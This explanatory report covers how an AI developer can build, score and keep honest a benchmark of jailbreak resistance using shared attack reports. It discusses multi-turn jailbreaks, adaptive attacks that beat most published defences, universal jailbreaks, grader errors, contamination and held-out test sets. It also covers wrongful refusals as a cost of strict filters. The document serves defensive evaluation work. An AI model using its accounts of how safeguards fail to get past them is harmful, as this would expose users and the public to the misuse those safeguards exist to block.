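### What misuse records leave out

Records of misuse contain only the misuse that someone detected. Suppose 100 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use B's model, and B's monitoring catches 80 of the careless attackers and 5 of the careful ones. Careless attackers then make up 94% of B's records but only half of the attackers. B could correct for this if it knew its detection rates. Its red team can help estimate them by imitating both types of attacker without warning the monitoring staff, but the testers can only imitate attackers they have thought of.

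The records also depend on which product attackers choose. Google's records cover only groups that used Gemini. Sharing between developers fills part of this gap, so B has good reason to want A's records as well as its own. Sharing doesn't help with attackers who run an open model on their own machines, since no developer can see what they ask.

The records are also skewed because people ask a model for help it seems able to give. If an old model wrote poor malware, few attackers will have asked it for any, and its records will make malware look unimportant just as a new model becomes good at it. UK AISI warns that its own set of short hacking tasks covers only some of the abilities a real attack needs, and a test based entirely on old requests will also have gaps. B should use the records to add tasks to the test, and shouldn't drop a bottleneck because nobody has asked about it yet.

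The attackers in Google's records also differ from the ones developers mostly worry about. The Forum found that its members' danger thresholds focus on people with little skill and rarely address highly skilled, well-funded groups. The Gemini records cover known groups of the latter kind, so they are better evidence of how AI saves an expert time than of whether it could enable a novice to hack.

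### Biology, where records are scarce

People who design biological tests have much less data to work with. Google says its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse are highly uncertain because there is little historical data. It bases its threat models on published literature, case studies and expert opinion.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an example of a threat model for a test. A hypothetical developer is concerned about a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, trying to make one of the most dangerous pathogens. The developer assumes that laboratory technique is a major barrier for the group, so it tests whether the model can solve problems that come up in virology experiments. Because the assumption is written down, an expert can dispute it, for example by arguing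 that such groups mostly fail because they can't obtain the pathogen. If that is true, the test measures the wrong step, and a high score is less alarming.

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole path to a bacterial attack. Their 1,010 questions account for attackers of different abilities and include non-biological steps. In a trial on one open model, 15 specialists in biology, biosecurity and covert operations rated the model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger, and estimated whether a user would accept each answer or look elsewhere.

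Experts grade the answers, so the benchmark needs no answer key and is less of an information hazard. This let the researchers ask about real biological weapons agents. Many other tests substitute safer bacteria, but a model may have read quite different material about those. But each specialist had to rate between 200 and 400 answers, which B couldn't easily repeat for every new version of its model.

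*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises this framework for focusing on separate tasks and for lacking both a scale of how much an answer increases the danger and a full account of how misuse develops. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models as agents, is meant to connect the tasks. Ideally, each task corresponds to one step on a path to harm, so that the scores together indicate whether a model could complete the path. The threat models draw on past bioterrorist attempts and on what new technology might allow. *ABC-Bench* also calls for precise human baselines, to show how much a model adds to what people can already do.

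A model's success rate on the whole path depends on its score at each step and on whether failures at different steps are related. If it passes each of five steps 80% of the time and the failures are independent, it completes the path about 33% of the time. If the same runs tend to succeed at every step, the rate could be as high as 80%. B would have to run the steps together to find out which figure is closer.

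No written test can show whether a novice could do the physical work. Google describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a low score is more informative than a high one. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which the Forum coordinated and partly funded. The trial compared novices who did laboratory work with help from AI models to novices who had only the internet. This tests the assumption that technique is the barrier much more directly than a written test does, but it is slow, and Google was already replacing the Gemini model used in the trial, 2.5 Pro.

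## Building and scoring a safeguard benchmark from shared attacks

Company B also needs a benchmark that runs with the safeguards on, to find out whether each new version of its product is easier or harder to jailbreak than the last. B can build it partly from the attacks company A has shared. The score depends heavily on which attacks B includes, how many attempts it allows and how it grades the replies, so B should settle all three before it looks at any results.

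### The parts of the benchmark

A safeguard benchmark has six parts, and shared reports supply only some of them:

| Part | What A's reports supply | What B must add |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The requests A happened to use | Requests that cover the harms in B's threat model |
| Attack families | Descriptions and examples of attacks | A way to apply each attack to new requests |
| Matched harmless requests | Usually nothing | A legitimate request that resembles each harmful one |
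| System under test | A's model version and settings, for reference | B's own product, with a record of its version, filters and settings |
| Grader | Perhaps A's grading rule | A rule that fits B's policy, and a check of the grader against human judgement |
| Combining rule | Nothing | A way to turn thousands of results into a few scores |

B must make sure that the harmful requests really are harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that other researchers had written to break AI companies' usage policies. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if a model had answered it. In the original study, models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without a jailbreak, and these rates probably reflect the choice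 of requests as much as the models.

B should therefore send every harmful request in plain form as well. If the model answers it anyway, the jailbreak deserves no credit.

A's jailbreak is hard to turn into a fixed test because it runs over many messages. If B replays A's side of the conversation, B's model will reply differently from A's, and the later messages may no longer make sense. B could instead have another language model write each new message in response to its own model's last reply. This is more realistic, but it adds randomness, so B would need more runs to get a stable score.

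To go beyond the conversations A recorded, B needs a program that applies the same attack to other requests. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) addresses a similar problem for published research by turning attacks described in papers into tests that anyone can run.

Finally, B has to sort the attacks into families. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, recommends classifying them by how they manipulate the model and putting each attack in exactly one category. Otherwise two people may sort the same attack differently, and B's score for each family will depend on who sorted the attacks.

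### Public safeguard benchmarks

Three research benchmarks from 2024 shaped current practice. HarmBench gave researchers a common set of harmful behaviours for comparing automated attacks and defences. JailbreakBench responded to papers that calculated success rates in incompatible ways and often withheld the attacks or the code. A jailbroken model sometimes agrees to help but gives a vague or useless answer, so StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing the answer is as well as whether the model refused.

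The choice of attacks strongly affects how robust a defence appears. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people try to elicit HarmBench's harmful behaviours from defended models over several messages. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates for automated single-message attacks.

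MLCommons released a draft of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, v0.5, in October 2025. The software sends each of 1,200 harmful requests, in 12 categories, to the system being tested, first in plain form and then with each attack tactic, and a language model judges whether each reply is acceptable (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*). The main result is the "Resilience Gap", the drop in the share of acceptable replies when the attacks are added.

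Goel and colleagues tested 39 open text models. Under attack, the average share of acceptable replies fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Thirty-five models received a lower grade under attack, and none got better than "Good" on a scale from "Poor" to "Excellent". For five models that accept both images and text, the share fell from 83.3% to 58.0%, although the researchers tried only two tactics on them.

The gap alone can mislead B. Requests for sexual content had the smallest gap of any category, 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of acceptable replies under attack, 52.9%. The gap was small because the systems had already answered so many of the plain requests badly. B should report the rates with and without attacks as well as the gap.

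In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026. In February it instead published v0.7, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), which presents a classification of attacks and a method for building a benchmark but no new test to run. In June MLCommons still listed v0.5 on its website as the current jailbreak benchmark and labelled it a draft.

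B can't rely on this benchmark to test for A's jailbreak, because v0.5 and v0.7 include only attacks that fit in one message and A's needs a long conversation. B also can't use v0.5 to see how its competitors are doing, because MLCommons tested no closed models and didn't name the systems it did test.

### One attempt or many

The simplest attack success rate allows one attempt per item. B sends each item once and divides the number of successes by the number of items. But an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

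1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2% and k is 50, the result is about 64%. A product that looks safe after one attempt per item may offer little protection against someone who can keep trying for an afternoon.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every item, which is rarely true. Here are three invented products that all have an average single-attempt rate of 2%:

| How success varies between items | Items broken within 50 attempts |
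|---|---|
| Every item works 2% of the time | 64% |
| 4% of items work half the time, the rest never | 4% |
| 2% of items always work, the rest never | 2% |

If repeated attempts on the same item are independent, putting B's average rate into the formula gives the highest figure consistent with that average. The measured figures for real products are usually lower, as GPT-5.6 Sol's was in the prompt-injection results for 15 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

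Chouldechova and colleagues showed the effect of differences between items in an experiment on two small Llama 2 models. They sent each of 100 harmful requests 49 times under each of 49 settings, some of which made the model's replies more random. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, while the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness made some easy requests less likely to work, but it also gave a small chance of success to many requests that had almost never worked, and that chance accumulated over 49 attempts.

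B should therefore run each item several times and count how many items break at least once. It can also use the same runs to estimate the result for fewer attempts. If B runs an item n times and c of the runs succeed, the chance that a random selection of k runs includes a success is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An item that worked once in ten runs has a 50% chance of succeeding within five attempts. B calculates this chance for each item and then takes the average, which avoids assuming that all items are equally hard.

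The right k depends on the threat model. If B normally bans an account after about ten warnings, k = 10 roughly describes an attacker with one account. An attacker with 31 accounts, like the gang in B's red-team exercise, gets about 310 attempts.

B also has to check k before comparing its results with anyone else's. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that gives the rate of successful prompt injection within 15 attempts. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. If attempts were independent and items equally hard, a product that fails on 1% of single attempts would have a rate of 14% within 15 attempts, so its 1% can't be compared directly with Argon's 2.3%.

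### Combining attack families

Suppose the shared reports give B 900 items from a well-known attack family and 100 from A's long-conversation family. B's product fails on 9 of the 900 and 40 of the 100 (invented numbers). B can summarise this in at least three ways:

| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | 49 / 1,000 | 4.9% | What share of these particular items succeeded? |
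| Family average | (1% + 40%) / 2 | 20.5% | How well does the product resist the known families if each counts equally? |
| Worst family | 40 / 100 | 40% | How well would an attacker do who knew which family to use? |

The pooled rate is low only because B received many examples of an attack that rarely works. It would estimate how often real attackers succeed if the benchmark contained each attack family in the same proportion as real attacks. B can get a better estimate by weighting the families according to its own misuse records. If 30% of recorded attempts used long conversations and the rest used the well-known family, the weighted rate would be 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%. Misuse records may still skew this estimate, since B may be better at detecting one family than the other.

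The family average doesn't change when someone sends B another hundred near copies, but it does change when B redraws the boundaries between families. If B splits the long-conversation family into two and both halves succeed 40% of the time, the average rises to 27% even though the product is the same. If B adds eight families of attacks that never succeed, the average falls to 4.1%.

AILuminate applies every attack tactic to every request, so each tactic counts equally and no request gets extra weight. Goel and colleagues found that two tactics greatly reduced the systems' scores while another had almost no effect, and they acknowledge that including weak tactics dilutes the effect of strong ones. A developer that chose its own list of tactics could improve its score by adding attacks that rarely work.

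The worst family's score is usually the most informative of the three for deciding whether to release a product, because attackers share methods that work. But with many small families, the worst result may be bad luck. Suppose B tests 20 families with 20 items each, and every family has a true success rate of 5%. There is still a 79% chance that at least one will show a rate of 15% or more. B should run new items from the worst family before it concludes that it has found a special weakness.

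FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard scores models differently, by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) says that FAR.AI's researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology.

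By that definition, FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 (about $58 each), 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (about $278 each), and none for the other two models. This is a good measure of how cheaply an attacker can get a reusable jailbreak, but it leaves out attacks below the cut-off, and FAR.AI calls its standard a floor. For example, a model that complied with 70% of requests under every attack would have no universal jailbreaks.

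None of these rules accounts for how much harm each success would do. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks, which might help (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, November 2026). It gives a jailbreak zero to three points each for how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The gain in ability matters most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a low rating however easy it is to use or discover.

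B could use ratings like these to report serious and minor jailbreaks separately. Weighting the success rate by the ratings would be a mistake, because nobody has shown that a jailbreak rated 3 does three times as much harm as one rated 1. The Forum was collecting comments on the draft until 21 December and advised people not to rely on it yet.

### When the grader is wrong

No one can read every reply in a large benchmark, so B uses a language model as the grader. Two numbers describe the grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes.

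Suppose B's product has a true attack success rate of 1%, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate (all invented figures). In 1,000 attempts there are 10 real successes. The grader correctly flags 9 of them and wrongly flags about 20 of the 990 failures. The measured rate is about 2.9%, nearly three times the true one, and about two-thirds of the flagged successes are false positives.

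If B knows both error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (observed rate − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02)

With an observed rate of 2.88%, this correction gives 1%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction is only as accurate as B's estimates of the error rates. Suppose B estimated the false-positive rate by having people check 200 failed attacks, and found that the grader had wrongly flagged 4. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from about 0.8% to 5%. The corrected success rate would be about 2.3% at the low end of that interval, but at the high end it would be negative, which is impossible. So B has learned only that its true success rate is between zero and about 2.3%.

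The AILuminate draft shows the same problem on a larger scale. Its grader missed 17.1% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. At those rates, a system that gave harmful replies only 1% of the time would appear to do so 30% of the time. The 39 text systems had an observed rate of 20.1% on plain requests, which is lower than the false-positive rate, so correcting for the grader's errors gives a harmful-reply rate of about −18%.

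This is probably because Goel and colleagues measured the errors on attacked prompts, and the grader may be more accurate on replies to plain ones. B should measure its grader's accuracy on the same kinds of reply the benchmark will produce. Goel and colleagues say the grader isn't accurate enough for version 1.0, but that comparing every system with a reference system compensates for some of the noise. The comparison helps only if the grader makes similar mistakes on every system.

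A grader often makes different errors on different systems, which can distort comparisons between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it measures a rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. They also cite a real case in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of replying for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. Error rates can also vary by attack. For example, an attack made of garbled text may produce a garbled reply that confuses the grader. MLCommons therefore recommends checking the grader separately on each attack family.

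When successes are rare, B can take the simpler step of having a person check every flagged reply. In the example of 1,000 attempts, one person can read all 29 flagged replies in an afternoon and throw out the 20 mistakes. The one success the grader missed would still be hard to find among the 971 replies it did not flag. B can roughly estimate how many successes the grader misses by giving it known successes from the red-team exercise and counting how many it catches.

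### Wrongful refusals

A product that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so B must also use the matched harmless requests to measure how often its safeguards block people with legitimate questions.

Scale AI's *Fortress* shows one way to do this. Experts wrote more than 1,000 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless one. Every model gets one score for risk and another for refusing the harmless prompts. A panel of language models grades the responses using criteria specific to each prompt.

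The matched request should stay close to the harmful one. If the harmful request is for help breaking into a hospital's network, the matched one might come from a hospital employee who wants to find out whether someone has already broken in. B should also put some harmless requests into the form the attack uses. A filter trained on A's conversations may have learned to react to any long discussion of security, and B won't notice unless some of the long discussions it tests are harmless.

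Attackers are rare, so even a small rise in the rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B's product receives a million security questions in a month and 1,000 of them are attacks. A stricter filter cuts the attack success rate from 15% to 3% but raises wrongful refusals from 2% to 12% of legitimate requests. It stops 120 more attacks and turns away about 100,000 more legitimate requests. That may be worth it if the attacks could shut down hospitals, but not if they only produce insults.

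B can make this choice more deliberately by running the benchmark at several levels of filter strictness and recording both rates at each. It may find that a slightly looser filter stops nearly as many attacks with far fewer wrongful refusals. It may also decide to be strict about pathogens and more relaxed about ordinary software bugs.

### Testing in other languages

Attackers don't all write in English, and safeguards often work less well in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) describes a joint test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with government bodies from several other countries. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Across the five categories of harm tested, protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

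The automated graders also disagreed with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Such errors can hide a weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks on B's product succeed 20% of the time in English and 30% in Telugu. The grader has a 2% false-positive rate in both languages, but it catches 90% of successes in English and only 50% in Telugu. The measured success rates will be about 20% in English and 16% in Telugu, so the product will look safer in Telugu even though attacks succeed more often there.

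The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating the grader in each language and reporting the results separately. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because researchers don't yet know whether safeguards fail in other languages mainly because of the model or because of the filters around it. Separate tests can help the developer see which to repair.

A single average would be particularly misleading if some languages had few tests. The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, which came out in July 2026, contains 4,216 tests in eight languages, selected from more than 42,000 submissions. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* reports that 33.4% of the tests are in Swahili and 3.2% in Akan. If attacks on a model always succeeded in Akan but failed in every other language, the pooled attack success rate would be 3.2%. The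 benchmark's publishers have released the tests without results for particular models.

Translation may change the meaning of B's English items, and it misses harms that depend on local laws, institutions or ways of speaking. The Forum prefers tests that native speakers write with experts in the relevant danger, but such people are scarce. Each translator, reviewer or translation service that handles a dangerous item could also leak it, and the Forum's agreement may not allow B to show them A's material. B will probably have to test a few languages thoroughly, chosen by where its users and known attackers are, and run a smaller set of attacks in many more.

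### Comparing results from different tests

B may want to know whether its model is safer than A's. In the first checks, A's jailbreak worked on 30% of attempts against A's model and 15% against B's. This difference doesn't establish that B's model is safer, because A's engineers developed the attack on their own model and could adjust it until it worked there, while B only replayed the finished attack. An attack developed on B's model might well work more often against B's model than against A's.

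Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons have flaws of this kind. They say a comparison is meaningful only if both tests are trying to measure the same thing and each measures it accurately. A larger sample can't fix a comparison that fails either condition, because it only makes the flawed result more precise.

One study reported an 89% success rate for a new attack method and 31% for an established one. The new method had 392 attempts at each request and counted as successful if any reply was harmful, while the established method had one attempt. With 392 independent attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison therefore couldn't show which method was better.

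They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with highly random sampling and no jailbreak. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts. Different graders scored the two results, so the comparison is only approximate, but much of that method's apparent strength may have come from the number of attempts.

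*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) makes several of the same criticisms, including that studies confuse single attempts with many and use different graders. *JailbreakBench* had already raised the problem of incomparable rates in 2024, and public benchmarks have not solved it.

To compare its product with A's, B would need to agree with A on what counts as success, which requests to use, how many attempts to allow and what access the attacker has. They would also have to check the grader on replies from both products. Agreeing on success may be the hardest part, because the companies can reasonably have different policies. Wang and colleagues point out that a product for novelists might properly allow material that a maths tutor for children should refuse. A and B could avoid this problem by testing only requests that both policies clearly forbid, such as help with an attack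 on a hospital.

They would also need to treat both products equally when developing the attacks, for example by giving the same testers the same amount of time on each product, then running all the resulting attacks on both. If that is too much work, A and B can still compare each product with its own earlier versions. B can do this without A's cooperation, but it has to keep the items, the number of attempts and the grader the same, or rerun the old version whenever it changes one of them.

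## Keeping a safeguard benchmark informative once its attacks are known

Company B can compare two versions of its product by running the same items on both. But B also wants its product to resist those items, and the Frontier Model Forum's covered uses include both training on a shared report and testing with it. Once B has trained on A's conversations, a good score on them is weak evidence of how the product would handle other attacks.

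### How a score improves when resistance doesn't

Suppose 30 of A's 200 conversations succeed on B's product, a rate of 15%, and only 2 of the same conversations succeed after B trains its filter on all 200. The filter may have learned to detect when a conversation is drifting towards a forbidden request. Or it may have learned only a few phrases that A's engineers kept using, or memorised the 200 texts. B would measure 1% in all three cases. An attacker who hears about the jailbreak and writes a conversation in their own words would probably fail in the first case and succeed in the other two.

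B can get a misleadingly good score even if it never trains on the benchmark's attacks. Suppose it builds 20 versions of the filter, tests each on the same 100 attacks and keeps the one with the best score. If every version lets through 10% of such attacks on average, and their results are independent, the best of the 20 will typically let through about 5% in the test. On new attacks, it will let through about 10%. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of what benchmarks for language models measure, warns that repeated efforts to do well on a popular benchmark inflate scores in this way, and that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

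Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, have entered a model's training data. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, distinguishes several forms: the item itself, a paraphrase, the document the item came from, and a later discussion of the benchmark. Each can improve a score by a different amount. Contamination makes a capability benchmark overstate the danger, because the model remembers answers it couldn't have worked out. It makes a safeguard benchmark understate the danger, because the model has learned to refuse those particular requests.

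Models that can search the web may also find leaked answers during the test. Anthropic revised its system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding unintended solutions to problems in BrowseComp, a public benchmark of difficult web searches. It flagged 11 problems in one configuration and reran them with the leaks blocked. The model still solved 8, so Anthropic could tell that the leaks had made little difference to the overall score, which fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

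### What a defence learns from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a defence has learned to block an attack or only the examples it was shown. The researchers let a defence adapt to a few successful examples of an attack. They then measured how often the same attack worked on harmful requests that weren't in the examples, and how often altered versions of the attack worked.

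The study tested six attack strategies on three language models, each behind a filter that checked the user's input. Because a few real examples were too little training data, the study used another language model to write up to 1,000 imitations for each strategy. The best defence retrained the filter on these imitations. With just one real example of each strategy, it cut the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on variants of them.

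Both results are good, but the training worked much better against the original attacks than against the variants. If an attack and its variant had each worked half the time before the training, the attack would now work about 0.2% of the time and the variant about 3%. The gap was wider for some other defences. One that blocked suspicious patterns of text was among the strongest against the original attacks but lost much more of its advantage against the variants. A developer who tested only the original attacks could easily have chosen it.

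The experiment also suggests that B can hold back most of A's conversations from training. With the best defence, using the full number of imitations instead of none cut the average success rate across both tests from 12% to about 1.3%. B might therefore train on 20 of the 200 conversations, plus imitations of them, and keep 180 for testing. It would lose some protection, since most of the defences improved with more real examples, and it should train on more if 20 are too few.

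The variants in this experiment were versions of strategies the defence had seen, so the 15-fold improvement isn't evidence of how well the defence would handle a new attack family. Later results are mixed on how far such training generalises.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied jailbreaks that people had posted online between February and December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A detector retrained every week, using its own predictions as labels, missed about 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. Piet and colleagues say it would fail against a completely new kind of attack, and they assumed that attackers weren't trying to get around the detector.

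*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) is more encouraging. It tested a defence on four types of jailbreak that the defence hadn't been trained on, and each succeeded less than 10% of the time. But training helped much less against combinations drawn from some attack methods than from others. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) compared many filters on many datasets and similarly found that a filter's performance could vary greatly with the style of attack. B therefore can't assume that a defence that works against one unseen family of attacks will work against another.

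### Attackers who adapt

All these tests used attacks chosen in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 recent defences against adaptive attackers. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

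Nasr and colleagues tested a defence trained on examples of attacks. It had let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed public benchmark, but it let through 96% of adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the specific defence being tested. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants collectively beat every defence they were given. On a subset of the same scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time. The researchers conclude that defences with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

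This is strong evidence against relying on a fixed set, but it doesn't show that the defences were useless. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and in some tests they could see a filter's confidence score for whether an input was malicious. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, and didn't try to measure how hard it was to break.

That difficulty matters a lot for a company that runs its own product. Wang and colleagues argue that a developer can prevent most harm even when individual safeguards fail, because it can watch for patterns across many requests, ban accounts and patch new jailbreaks before they spread. In B's first red-team exercise, developing the attack set off 310 warnings, so the ransomware gang would have used up about 31 accounts, at a cost of $620. If testers set off ten times as many warnings developing an equally effective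 attack after B's repairs (again an invented figure), the gang would need about 310 accounts. Those would cost $6,200, which is more than its whole budget of $5,000. B's product would then be safer against this gang, even though the finished attack would succeed as often as before.

This reply has limits. Adding more filters didn't stop the adaptive attackers in Nasr and colleagues' tests, so the extra cost has to come from a different kind of measure, such as a ban. The gang could also buy a finished jailbreak instead of developing one. And bans come too late if a single answer could do catastrophic harm. Peng and colleagues likewise say their own method suits misuse that takes many requests better than misuse that takes one. B should therefore report how much an adaptive attack cost as well as how often it worked, and give the cost less weight for pathogens than for ordinary fraud.

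### The antivirus precedent

Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors to antivirus software, whose testers faced B's problem long ago. In 1993 a researcher started the WildList, a shared list of the viruses that contributors had found on real users' computers. It corrected a flaw in earlier tests, which often used large collections of viruses that few users would encounter. The magazine Virus Bulletin later based a certification on the list. To pass, a product had to detect every virus on the list and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files.

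Antivirus companies contributed to the list and could obtain the samples, so they could make sure before a test that their products recognised each one. Good products came to score at or near 100%. A pass showed that a company kept up with known viruses, which customers needed, but not how its product would handle a virus that appeared the following week.

Testers kept the old certification and added other tests. In one, they froze a product and tested it on malicious software that first appeared afterwards. In another, they visited malicious websites with all the product's protections switched on, because a product might miss a malicious file but still block its actions.

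B can easily copy the first idea by running each newly reported attack on its current product before anyone trains on the attack. If the attack belongs to a new family, the result is a fair measure of how the product handles a kind of attack it wasn't trained on. The main difference from antivirus testing is that new malicious programs appear in huge numbers, while B may receive only a few new attack families a year, so it will have to combine the results of several reports.

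### Splitting the attacks

If B divides its items at random, half of A's conversations would go into training and half into the test. Because these conversations are near copies of each other, a filter that had learned A's favourite phrases would again score well. B should instead assign each family entirely to training or to testing. With ten families, for example, it could train on seven and test on three, after checking that none of the three is a known attack under another name.

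B also needs to split the harmful requests between training and testing. If every attack in training asks about hospitals, the filter may learn to react to the word "hospital". Peng and colleagues avoided this by using different requests for training and for each of their two tests.

Finally, B needs variants of the seven families it trained on. Its red team can write them, as long as the writers don't also train the filter.

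Withholding whole families of attacks means that B doesn't train against some attacks it knows about. B shouldn't withhold any attack that gets serious help from the live product. For the held-out families, it can use attacks that fail on the current product or do little harm, along with new reports that it tests before training on them. This makes the held-out set somewhat easier to defend against than the attacks B fears most, so B should treat the score on that set as optimistic.

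### Protecting the held-out set

*Measuring what Matters* recommends keeping a held-out set of items for uncontaminated testing. A separate team should store it, run it and give the engineers only the overall rates. If the engineers learn which items failed, they will fix those, and the set will soon be as well known as the old one. The team should also limit the number of runs, for example to two candidates per release, because the more candidates it tests, the more the best score tends to overstate performance. This effect made the best of 20 filters look twice as good as it was.

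If a held-out item reveals a dangerous weakness, the team has to tell the engineers and stop treating the item as held out, because protecting customers matters more than preserving a benchmark item.

Test items can also leak through B's own systems. When the team runs a held-out attack on the finished product, the product logs it like any other conversation. A detector that retrains every week on recent traffic, like the one Piet and colleagues built, would train on the held-out attacks. B needs to label test accounts and remove their conversations from any data it might train on.

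Marking the files helps prevent such accidents. B can put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in every file and set its training filters to discard any document that contains it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a second use for the string. A model that can complete it from the first few characters has almost certainly seen the file. But the string doesn't help once someone retypes or paraphrases an item. Software that searches training data for matching text also misses paraphrases, and training on them can still raise a model's score.

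*Excess Separability* describes another check, which uses the order of the items. B can calculate the probability the model assigns to the items in their original order and in 99 random orders. If the model has never seen the file, each order is equally likely to rank as the most probable, so the original has only a 1% chance of ranking first. This check, too, misses paraphrases and items that leaked one at a time.

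Sharing makes it harder to keep test items held out. When A sends the same 200 conversations to five companies, each may train on them, and A may already have done so. B can keep its own copy out of training, but it can't treat A's items as held-out when it tests anyone else's model. A and the recipients could agree to use a marked part of each report only for testing. Otherwise, a fair comparison between companies needs items that none of them has received.

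### Retiring and replacing items

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that how much you can learn from a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's age, its exposure and the mix of easy and hard items left in it. B should retire a held-out item when engineers have seen it or a copy has leaked. Because many leaks go unnoticed, B should also retire every item at a fixed age. If B replaces the oldest quarter of the set every three months, no item stays for more than a year.

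B can move retired items to the set of known attacks and run them on each new version, since later training may undo an old fix. It should also review the harmful requests, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that threat models lose their value without regular updates from real-world observation.

Each time B replaces items, it has to rerun the previous version of its product on the new set. Suppose attacks from unseen families succeeded 30% of the time last quarter and succeed 36% of the time on this quarter's set. If the new set succeeds 42% of the time against last quarter's product, the product has improved and the attacks have become harder to block. B therefore has to keep old versions of the model and its filters runnable for at least a few quarters.

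### Reporting three rates

B trains its filter on the seven families and tests the product before and after. All the numbers are invented, and no test item appeared in the training data:

| Attacks in the test | Items | Successes before training | Successes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, with new harmful requests | 300 | 60 (20%) | 3 (1%) |
| Variants of known attacks | 100 | 20 (20%) | 8 (8%) |
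| Unseen families | 50 | 16 (32%) | 15 (30%) |
| All items pooled | 450 | 96 (21%) | 26 (6%) |

Of the 70 successes that disappeared, 57 were known attacks, 12 were variants and only one came from an unseen family. The pooled rate makes the product look more than three times as hard to jailbreak, but most of that improvement is against known attacks. The 1% success rate for known attacks shows that B has dealt with the attacks in its reports. The 8% rate for variants better indicates what happens when an attacker modestly changes a published jailbreak. The 30% rate for unseen families shows that the training has so far done almost nothing against new kinds of attack.

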